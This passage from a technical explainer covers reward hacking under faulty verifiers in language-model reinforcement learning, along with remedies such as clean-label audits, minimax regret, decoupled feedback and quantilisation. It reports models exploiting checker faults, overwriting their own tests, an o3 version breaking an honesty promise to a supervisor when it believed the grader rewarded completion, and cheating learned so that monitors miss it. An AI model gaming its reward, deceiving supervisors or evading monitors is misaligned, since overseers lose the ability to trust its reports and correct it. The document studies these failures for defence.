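Advantages average to zero, so this covariance is the share of answers with the trait times their average advantage. The product in the table is therefore the initial rate at which training with a *perfect* checker would spread or remove the trigger. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from the equation closely tracked what happened in models trained with GRPO, including for traits the reward did not target.

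As a prediction of damage, the product is only a rough guide. "Reason step by" has a product about twice as negative as that of "let me verify", but one run collapsed and the other ended about where a perfect checker would have left it. The product leaves out the push from the faulty checker, which rewards every answer that contains the trigger. The study itself treats the two factors separately:

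- Common triggers with a negative advantage lead to collapse.
- Triggers with a positive advantage, common or rare, spread along with right answers and lead to a plateau.
- Rare triggers with a negative advantage die out.

The last result is surprising because the faulty checker rewards rare triggers too. A likely explanation is that right answers, which also earn the full reward, became common first, so the trigger no longer earned more than the alternative.

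The same reasoning explains the results when the checker responded to "python" only some of the time. At 80%, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. Qwen3's success rate fell at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited the trigger. An answer that earns a reward half the time is worse than an honest attempt once honest attempts succeed more than half the time.

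This is encouraging for the coding company, where fitted patches pass 90% of the time and honest repairs pass 62%. Extra tests that the agent cannot predict only have to bring the pass rate of fitted patches below that of honest repairs, even if some fitted patches still pass.

### A trusted check every few steps

The researchers also tried using the perfect checker on some training steps and the faulty one on the rest. With the faults that had caused a plateau, using the perfect checker on one step in ten was enough to turn the plateau into a delay. With the "python" fault, training still collapsed at that rate, only a little more slowly. Using the perfect checker on half the steps prevented the collapse.

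Each step used 256 answers and a run lasted 500 steps, so these schedules need 12,800 and 64,000 clean labels. The first might be feasible for a company that can check patches with a slow but reliable set of tests, but neither is realistic if engineers have to read every patch.

In most of these runs, the models kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The faulty checker's false-alarm rate still rose to 1. Since every answer then passed the faulty checker, the models learned only from the trusted steps. A designer who corrects a run this way can no longer use the faulty checker to measure the result.

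The main results held across three random seeds and on a 32-billion-parameter model. But the study covers only one arithmetic task, and its planted faults are simpler than those in a real test suite, which may have many faults at once.

### Faults that learners found for themselves

Gupta and Joshi collect cases in which nobody deliberately introduced the fault. In one, a language model used as a judge tended to approve any text that began like a reasoned solution. After training, 94% of the learner's outputs consisted of a single stock opening.

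In another study, researchers trained a model ten times on mathematics problems against a judge that answered yes or no. Five of the runs collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into giving empty answers. The other five used the same faulty judge and did not collapse, so chance partly determines whether a learner finds the fault. Retraining the judge on known false alarms prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets. The average number of false alarms per run fell from 655 to 42, but a few bad runs had inflated the first figure, and the median fell only from 168 to 40. A fresh search still found inputs that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

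The kind of judge also matters. In a comparison on mathematics, the learner exploited a fine-tuned judge that generates text, but not a judge that only classifies answers. With the text-generating judge, the learner's reward diverged from its true accuracy near step 450.

Checkers that are ordinary programs can also have exploitable faults. One logic task asks the model to work out a general rule from labelled examples, but the checker tests only whether the answer labels each example correctly, so a model can list the labels instead of finding a rule. From about step 250 of training, true performance stalled while the reward kept rising, and by step 500 the two were 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. A stricter checker, which tests whether an answer still works on another problem with the same structure, kept the gap near zero.

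Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. At first they scored each investigation separately, and the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same target worked better, but they also had to include targets with no hidden bad behaviour to keep false accusations rare.

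### Rewarding the majority answer

A designer without an answer key can ask the model the same question many times and reward the answers that agree with the majority. This works well at first. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, 92% of the rewards were right at the start, even though only 37% of the majority answers were. The model's wrong answers were scattered, so few matched a wrong majority and most correctly earned no reward.

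Training removes that protection because it makes the answers more alike. Suppose the majority answer to a question is wrong and 20% of the wrong answers agree with it. Then α is 0.20 for that question. Right answers never match the majority, so β is 1 and

J = 1 − 0.20 − 1 = −0.20

With a negative J, training makes the wrong majority larger. Once 90% of the wrong answers agree, J is −0.90.

The reward measures agreement, so it rises throughout. It kept rising even as the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 in the run mentioned earlier, and as the share of right answers fell from 44.0% to 2.4% in another. The method can still bring large gains on small sets of problems, but in one study, every reward of this kind eventually led to collapse with a full training set, within roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings.

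A little outside information can help a lot. When researchers required a formal proof of the majority answer before rewarding it, three models did about as well on average over nine benchmarks as they did when trained with true answers. In one case the averages were 35.40 and 35.56. In another experiment, clean labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when those problems were chosen carefully, but not when they were chosen at random.

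### Errors that did no measurable harm

Many faulty detectors are harmless. In Zhang's experiment, test suites that accepted some wrong programs raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20. The wrong programs that one suite accepts may have little in common with those that another accepts, leaving the learner no general trick to learn. Gupta and Joshi add that 16 sample programs per task were enough to predict where wrong programs would earn reward, and that repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of this undeserved reward.

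A learner may also never produce the trigger. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* repeated the "python" experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. The model never wrote the word, so training went as if the checker were perfect. In a separate experiment with eight biases planted in a judge, learners found six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never found the other two.

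A model's behavior before reinforcement learning can determine whether it learns to cause false alarms. In one set of experiments, models could overwrite their own test programs, but only two of eight learned to do so from reinforcement learning alone. The researchers also had six models first imitate recorded solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated even after imitating these solutions.

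A harmless run is therefore weak evidence that a detector is safe, because another model, or the same model with another random seed, might find the fault. The evidence that faults are dangerous is also limited. Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that trained a model, and 44 of them used one from the Qwen family. Several of the main results rest on a single seed or a single pairing of learner and judge.

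### Answer keys that repeat the learner's mistakes

An answer key can contain errors that the learner already makes and so doesn't need to discover. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) built such a key from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers that were initially judged wrong. They removed the answers that turned out to be right and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems.

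The model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct answers, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. But its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct answers, because the key matched answers the model already tended to give. The drop in score was smaller when less of the key was wrong. With 10% wrong, it was 1.5 points, which is small enough to be chance.

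Forward correction failed on such keys even with the true error rates. To see why, suppose that on every question the model gives the right answer 40% of the time, its most common wrong answer 30% of the time, and other wrong answers 30% of the time. Half of the answer key's entries are right, and the other half list the model's most common wrong answer.

| | α | β | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a right key | 0 | 0 | 1 |
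| Questions with a wrong key | 0.50 | 1 | −0.50 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

On half of the questions, training pushes the model towards its most common wrong answer, even though the average J is positive and the theory for constant error rates therefore predicts only slower learning. The surrogate reward computed from the average error rates is 3 for a pass and −1 for a fail, so on those questions the wrong answer gets 3 and the right answer gets −1. Forward correction gives them 0.50 and −0.50. A correction that treats all questions alike can't fix this, because it would have to reverse the direction of training on only half of them.

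When half of the answers in the key were wrong, forward correction and four other modified algorithms scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than ordinary GRPO trained on correct data.

Human mistakes had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a widely used set of database questions and found errors in 372. Models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than models trained on examples corrected by hand. Forward correction again failed to close the gap reliably.

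### Whether the learner aims at the verdict

None of these experiments shows that a model was aiming at its detector's verdict. The "Certainly" model may just have picked up a habit. The difference matters if the detector changes. If a company replaced its tests, a coding agent with a habit of writing one kind of fitted patch would keep writing it, while an agent that aims at the verdict would work out what the new tests check and fit its patches to those.

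Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, test for this by changing what a model believes about its grader, the program that scores its outputs. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that such beliefs change its behaviour. The procedure is as follows:

1. Write thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one behaviour and another party, such as the developer, prefers the opposite.
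2. Write a matching set with the two preferences swapped.
3. Train one copy of the model on each set.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they show the behaviour.

The grader's preference is left out of the prompt because a capable model might recognise a test and act accordingly. The second party is also necessary because a model that learned only that the grader prefers a certain coding style might adopt that style after inferring that users want it too.

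The method was tested on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please a known party. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party every time.

They then applied it to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could complete the work only by breaking that promise.

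| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewards completion multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early version and by 68 for the late one.

The same trend appeared on average across 14 sets of coding tasks, where the preferences concerned harmless matters such as which quotation marks to use. The model's choices changed little over the run when the documents gave two other parties conflicting preferences. When researchers trained gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests, its average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 points.

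These results are good evidence that training can strengthen the tendency, at least when developers leave out safety training. The trend was stronger in some tasks than in others, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. The documents about one party might also have been more persuasive than those about another, despite efforts to match them.

The usual way to keep an agent from learning a proxy is to add training cases where the proxy differs from the intended goal, but this may fail here. If the company adds bugs with better tests, an agent that aims at the verdict will fix those bugs properly, because the better tests reward proper fixes. It will then get as much reward as an agent that aims to fix the bugs.

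### Why varied training may favour it

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework is meant to help developers find and address the pressures that spread misaligned traits. For example, variety in the training tasks might spread reward-seeking.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives the intuition that a widely applicable way of thinking gets reinforced in more situations. Suppose the company runs 10,000 training attempts. If all of them involve one kind of bug, a trick for that kind and the general strategy "work out what the tests check" can each be reinforced up to 10,000 times. If the company spreads the attempts evenly over 100 kinds, each trick can be reinforced at most 100 times, but the general strategy can still be reinforced up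 to 10,000 times. The general strategy can then overtake the tricks even if it was much rarer to begin with.

*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and supports this with a toy model. In the model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training must be for it to dominate. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is nearly a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales, so each tenfold decrease in reward-seeking's initial frequency multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor.

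The argument applies to every general strategy, including "read the bug report carefully and find the cause", so varied training alone doesn't favour pursuing the verdict over pursuing the event. Pursuing the verdict has an advantage only where the two differ and it earns more reward from the tests. The o3 results are consistent with the hypothesis, but they follow a single training run over time and don't compare varied training with narrow training.

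### Signs to watch during training

The most useful record is the event rate from clean labels, plotted beside the training reward. If the error rates are constant and J is positive, the two always move in the same direction. Suppose the company's agent moves to 20% fitted patches, as in the previous section, so that its fix rate falls from 60% to 50% while its pass rate rises from 62% to 68%. With constant error rates, the pass rate would have fallen to 55%, and about 50 clean labels are enough to distinguish the 13-point difference from chance.

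The pass rate provides another check, which needs no new labels. If it exceeds 90%, the limit worked out earlier for the company's suite, the error rates have changed.

Average scores can hide lost abilities. In one study of majority-vote training, models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%, while the average score stayed level or rose. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend reporting results for each problem or category, and reporting success rates over several attempts as well as for a single attempt.

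The company has to repeat its audits on the agent's current patches often enough to catch changes during training. In the cases above, learners took between 68 and 478 steps to find faults, so auditing only at the start and end could miss the whole change. Reading the model's reasoning can't replace these audits. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that the two versions of o3 discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted on it in 39% to 42%.

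Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that lowering the reward when a monitor detects cheating can teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. A monitor that worked early in training may therefore fail later. Their alternative confines what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they remove after training. This has worked on small models with simple monitors. A company that only wants a warning of cheating can keep some of its clean labels and monitors out of the reward.

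A sudden rise in one style of output is the cheapest sign to track. Useful measures include the share of answers with the commonest opening, the share that are empty, and the typical length. By the Price equation, a style spreads at a speed proportional to

share × (1 − share) × difference in average reward

Fitted patches pass 28 percentage points more often than honest repairs. Their share grows at a rate of 0.0028 when it is 1% and 0.045 when it is 20%, which is 16 times as fast. A style can therefore stay rare for a long time and then take over within a few dozen steps, so the alarm should go off when the style's share reaches a few per cent.

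Such a jump in a style's share is a reason for the company to use its next clean labels on patches in that style. If the style has a 5% share, a random sample of 50 patches would contain only two or three examples, while 50 patches chosen for that style would show whether its false-alarm rate is closer to 0.20 or 0.90. The jump doesn't prove that anything is wrong, since in the arithmetic study one way of laying out equations also became common under the perfect checker.

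## Choosing a policy when the objective stays ambiguous

Even after audits and corrections, several objectives may fit everything the designer has observed. Researchers call these objectives the feasible set. The designer has to choose a policy without knowing which of them is right.

Suppose the company's tests pass every patch that rewrites a whole module, 90% of small patches, and 70% of patches that replace one function. Two explanations remain possible. Under "rewrites work", the tests are accurate for rewrites but pass many bad small patches. Under "small patches work", they are accurate for small patches but pass many bad rewrites. As before, a method's regret is how far it falls short of the best method under the same explanation.

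| Method | Fix rate if rewrites work | Fix rate if small patches work | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the module | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Write a small patch | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Replace one function | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Training on raw verdicts would favour rewrites, which pass most often but could result in a loss of 0.8 for the company. Replacing one function is the cautious choice because the loss is 0.3 under either explanation. Choosing between rewrites and small patches by coin toss would give an average loss of 0.4.

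Minimax regret picks the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) applies it to tasks whose rewards the designer knows only within limits. The paper contrasts it with maximin, which picks the policy with the best worst-case value, as does the earlier rule for rewards that nobody can ever see. Suppose one policy scores 1.0 or 0.1, depending on the explanation, and another always scores 0.15. Maximin picks the second because it scores 0.05 more in the bad case. Minimax regret picks the first because the second gives up 0.85 in the good case.

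Caution lowers average performance when the designer has good reason to favour one explanation. If "rewrites work" is 90% likely, rewriting fixes 91% of bugs on average and replacing one function fixes 69%. Replacing one function has the best average only if that probability is between 37.5% and 62.5%. Minimax regret ignores such probabilities, so it suits a designer who has no sound basis for them or can't accept the bad case.

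### Measuring the harm of ambiguity

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general measure of how much harm ambiguity can do. Each piece of feedback, such as "this attempt was at least as good as that one", rules out some reward functions, and those that remain form the feasible set. An application consists of the choices open to the designer and a loss for each choice under each reward function. The robust choice has the smallest worst-case loss over the feasible set. They call this worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for the application.

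In the example, the uninformativeness is 0.3 for choosing a method and 0.45 for reporting the fix rate of rewrites. That rate is either 1.0 or 0.1, so the safest figure to report is 0.55, which is off by 0.45 in either case. Neither explanation gives a fix rate of 0.55, so a robust answer can lie outside the feasible set.

The test by Skalse and colleagues, described earlier, checks only whether all the surviving rewards lead to the same answer. This measure also shows how large a loss a disagreement could cause. Lazzati and Metelli point out that most reward-learning methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and act as if it were true, without estimating the possible loss.

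Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, covers one application, which is estimating how much better one policy is than another. It doesn't train a policy. It accepts demonstrations by an expert who is known to be close to optimal, comparisons of two attempts, and comparisons of two policies. It works as follows:

1. From recorded episodes, estimate how often each policy takes each action in each state. For demonstrations, also explore the environment to learn how it responds to actions.
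2. Turn each piece of feedback into a constraint on the reward function.
3. Search the reward functions that meet every constraint for the largest difference between the two policies' average total rewards, M, and the smallest, m.
4. Report (M + m)/2 as the estimate and (M − m)/2 as the worst-case error.

The difference between rewriting a module and replacing one function is 0.3 under one explanation and −0.5 under the other. The estimate is the midpoint, −0.1, with an error of up to 0.4.

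Lazzati and Metelli prove that, given enough data, the error exceeds the uninformativeness by at most a chosen margin, with any chosen probability below 1. The upper limit on the number of episodes quadruples when the margin is halved, and it grows with the fifth power of the episode length. The proof requires some reward function to satisfy every constraint with room to spare, and the less room there is, the more data the algorithm needs.

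An example of Rob-ReL uses a simulated road where a person, Alice, likes passing some objects more than others. The true difference between two driving policies was 0.39. Six pieces of feedback narrowed it only to between −0.62 and 1.02, so Rob-ReL reported the midpoint, 0.20, with an error of up to 0.82. Using an arbitrary reward from the feasible set could have given an error of up to 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the feedback did not establish which policy Alice preferred. The test used exact knowledge of the policies and the environment, so it does not show how the method performs with limited data.

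The guarantee assumes correct feedback, which is a bigger limitation when detectors are fallible. One mistaken comparison can remove the true reward from the feasible set, and the reported worst case then means little. The company could loosen the constraints to allow for errors, but this would enlarge the feasible set and make the worst case less informative.

### Spending clean labels where the objectives disagree

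The company can reduce its regret by buying clean labels, but some labels are far more useful than others. Every rewrite fixes its bug if "rewrites work" is true, but only 10% do if "small patches work" is true. Labelling two rewrites is therefore nearly enough to tell which is true, because a single failure rules out "rewrites work", and two successes have only a 1% chance under "small patches work".

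Labels for patches that replace one function are much less informative, because the fix rates predicted under the two explanations are close, at 70% and 60%. The company would need about 240 of these labels to tell the explanations apart with a 5% chance of error either way. A random audit also requires many labels if the agent seldom produces rewrites. If rewrites are 2% of its output, the company has to label 100 random patches to get two rewrites on average.

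*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) turns this idea into a rule for choosing questions. The method first finds the policies that could plausibly be best, then asks about rewards that would tell them apart. Asking about a state is not useful if all these policies visit it equally often, however uncertain its reward, and a question is of little use if the policies it separates have almost the same value. Regan and Boutilier similarly use the minimax-regret solution to choose yes-or-no questions such as "is this reward at least 5?"

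Labels chosen this way can distinguish only between explanations the designer has thought of. A random audit can reveal a fault nobody suspected, and it estimates the error rates on the agent's current output without bias. The company should therefore reserve part of its budget for auditing random patches.

Training can also be designed to find cases where objectives disagree. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use the example of a mouse that learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. Going to the corner then scores almost as well as going to the cheese. If only 1% of the mazes distinguish the two goals and scores run from 0 to 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner has an average score at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best score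 may therefore leave the mouse going to the corner.

Their alternative adds an adversary that picks the mazes with the largest regret, so the adversary keeps moving the cheese until the mouse follows it. They prove that a policy within 0.01 of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within 0.01 of the best score in any mix of mazes from the same set. In their experiments, existing regret-based methods resisted the proxy better than ordinary training, but not in every case. The proof also assumes a reliable reward in the mazes that distinguish the goals, which correspond to the cases where the company needs clean labels.

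### Targeted labels in language-model training

Models that learn from their own majority answers tend to collapse. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested adding targeted labels to this kind of training. They trained on about 17,400 mathematics problems, with eight answers to each, and obtained the correct answer for 20% of them.

They measure the value of a label by the distance between two lists of advantages, one computed from the true answer and one from the majority answer. With eight answers, this distance is 0 if the majority answer is right and 2.8 if all eight are wrong. It reaches its maximum of 5.7 when the majority answer is wrong and all the others are right. Labels are therefore most valuable where the model already produces correct answers, but less often than a wrong one.

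Nobody can calculate the gap before buying the label, so their method, CARE, predicts it:

1. A small network estimates how likely each majority answer is to be right. The most reliable 10% to 25% of problems keep the majority answer as their label, with less weight where the network is less sure.
2. Another network predicts the gap for the remaining problems, and CARE buys labels for those with the largest predicted gaps.
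3. CARE drops the other problems from that training step.

The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Source of the labels | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers for every problem | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |
| Majority answers only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| True answers for a random 20%, majority answers for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| True answers for the 20% with the largest actual gaps, majority answers for the rest | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
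| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |

Runs with random labels gained almost nothing and still collapsed. CARE stayed stable and closed 55% to 88% of the gap between majority answers and true answers. On logic puzzles, the smallest model scored 21.0 with CARE and 6.4 with random labels.

Choosing the right problems to label explains only part of this. CARE also drops most of the unreliable problems, while the random method trains on them. Training the other methods on their labelled problems alone raised their scores, so wrong majority answers had been lowering them. The smallest model gained nothing from labels chosen by the actual gap as long as it kept training on the majority answers for the other problems.

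There is still good evidence that it matters which problems are chosen for labeling. In a preliminary test, every method could request labels only for problems where the majority answer was wrong. Choosing among these at random still led to collapse, while choosing by the actual gap largely prevented it. CARE's scores also fell when random selection replaced its second network.

The experiments cover mathematics and logic puzzles, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. Each label also provides more information there than at the coding company, because the correct answer to a mathematics problem shows which of the eight attempts are right, while an engineer's finding applies to only one patch.

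### Getting feedback from somewhere else

If the company can't label enough cases, it may be able to change how the learner gets feedback. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner gets information about a state's reward only while it is in that state. The household robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower therefore never gets evidence against the false reading. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, which lets the robot learn about the shower while it is in the kitchen.

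Corruption is assumed to depend on where the learner is when it receives a report, not on what the report is about. Suppose there are two states, and at most one corrupts reports. An ordinary learner sees a reward of 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1, depending on which state is corrupt, if either is. If the learner instead receives reports about both states from each state, and both sets of reports give 0 and 1, those must be the true rewards, since any other answer would require both states to be corrupt.

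If at most q states are corrupt, the learner can find every true reward as long as each state is visible either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. In the second case, a majority vote always gives the true reward. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply because the corruption is limited, and Everitt and colleagues prove that the learner's average regret per step then shrinks to zero. They did not test decoupled feedback experimentally.

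*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tests decoupled approval in a simulated 3D world. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It takes one, asks a supervisor how good the other would be, and learns only from the answer.

Suppose useful work should score 1 and pressing a button should score 0, but pressing adds 5 to whatever score the agent receives. An ordinary agent gets 1 for working and 5 for pressing, so it learns to press. If a decoupled agent presses half the time, the button adds an average of 2.5 to its feedback about either action. Work then scores 3.5 on average and pressing 2.5, so the agent learns to work. In the experiments, standard agents tampered with their feedback, while decoupled agents avoided tampering and still did the task well.

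The proof requires tampering to add the same amount to every answer. It also requires a supervisor who can judge an action's long-term consequences before anyone takes it.

Decoupling does not help when the thing being judged causes the same error wherever it is judged. A patch fitted to the visible tests passes them on every machine, so testing it on a different one produces the same false alarm. The company can use the method against patches that overwrite the test program, by judging each patch on a clean machine that no patch can alter. It needs a different detector to catch errors caused by gaps in the tests themselves.

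### Choosing at random among good options

Everitt and colleagues also study a remedy that needs no extra feedback. A quantilising agent sets a reward threshold and picks at random among all the states whose observed reward is above it, rather than going to the state with the highest observed reward. If genuine high rewards are common and corrupt ones are rare, the chosen state's reward is probably genuine.

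Suppose there are 1,000 states, one of which is corrupt, and rewards run from 0 to 1. The proof assumes that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that for any threshold t, at most a share t of the states have rewards below t. With a threshold of 0.968, at least 32 states qualify, and at most one of them is corrupt. The average true reward of these states is then at least about 0.968 × 31/32 = 0.94. In the worst case, an agent that goes to the state with the highest observed reward gets almost nothing.

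This was tested on a grid of 25 cells. One cell showed a reward of 1 but was actually worth 0, and between one and four goal cells were worth 0.9. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs.

| Goal cells | Q-learning | Quantiliser, threshold 0.2 | Quantiliser, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The quantiliser did far better when there were several goals, but its results varied widely between runs because it still chose the corrupt cell in some of them. With one goal and a threshold of 0.8, it scored 0.05, below the 0.45 it would get by choosing the goal and the corrupt cell equally often. The paper doesn't explain the low score.

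Quantilising reduces performance when the detector is reliable, because the agent accepts anything above the threshold. In a boat-racing game that Everitt and colleagues discuss, an agent circled in a lagoon and scored about 20% more than it would have by winning. A quantiliser would have to give up roughly that 20% to include the winning routes.

It also fails if bad options are common, since a thousand variants of a fitted patch would crowd out a few real repairs. The researchers' general version is meant to avoid this by sampling policies that earn their rewards in different states, but they describe it as impractical, and its guarantee is often weak.

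The company can still apply the principle by selecting from the agent's existing output. In the earlier example of honest repairs and fitted patches, if 1% of attempts are fitted patches, a patch chosen at random from those that pass has an 86% chance of fixing the bug. An agent trained until it writes only fitted patches fixes the bug 10% of the time.

Choosing from more attempts brings the problem back. Suppose a scoring model rates fitted patches above all others, and the company takes the best of 100 attempts. There is a 63% chance that at least one is fitted, and the company would then choose a fitted patch. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes a method that keeps the choice close to what the model would normally write, and proves that taking more samples then no longer lowers performance. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead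 lowers a response's score when that score is uncertain. Either method may reject a good answer because it is unusual.

### A decision procedure

The company should first audit a random sample of the current agent's patches, measuring α and β separately for each method the agent uses. It can then take the first option whose conditions hold.

1. **Train on the raw verdicts** if J is positive, the error rates are about the same for every method, each attempt gets one verdict, and the reward includes no costs or penalties. The verdicts then rank policies correctly. A better detector may add little at this point. Gupta and Joshi report that replacing a rule-based checker with a far more accurate one raised the trained model's score by only 0.8 points.

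2. **Correct the verdicts** if the company knows the error rates and the reward includes costs or penalties, or the rates differ between methods. In the earlier examples of both kinds, the learner chose the worse method without correction. Average error rates are not enough if the errors follow the learner's own mistakes, since correction failed in that case even with the true averages.

3. **Collect more evidence** if the surviving explanations favour different policies and the company can afford to tell them apart. The results with CARE support labelling the cases where a wrong verdict would mislead training most, and leaving out doubtful cases that nobody has labelled. Repairing the detector can also be cheap. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, an automated procedure repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60.

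4. **Limit optimisation** if the ambiguity remains but some policy has an acceptable largest regret. The current agent should be one of the policies in the comparison. If it scored 0.5 under both explanations, replacing one function would beat it either way. The quantilisation results support mild selection as well, provided that good options greatly outnumber those that fool the detector.

5. **Decline to train on this reward** if J is zero or negative, if the agent can trigger false alarms that the company can't remove, or if the current agent has the smallest largest regret. An agent that scored 0.75 if rewrites work and 0.65 if small patches work would have a largest regret of 0.25, so leaving it alone would be the cautious choice. Training on a poor detector can do real damage. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges that were right at most 81% of the time pushed a model below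 its starting score, while judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it.

The 81% and 92% figures are only a rough guide. The company's usual test suite is right on 84% of patches when the agent fixes 40% of bugs, and a model trained with random errors at the same rates still improved. If an agent could predict which bad patches the suite accepts, the suite would offer little protection, even with the same 84% accuracy.
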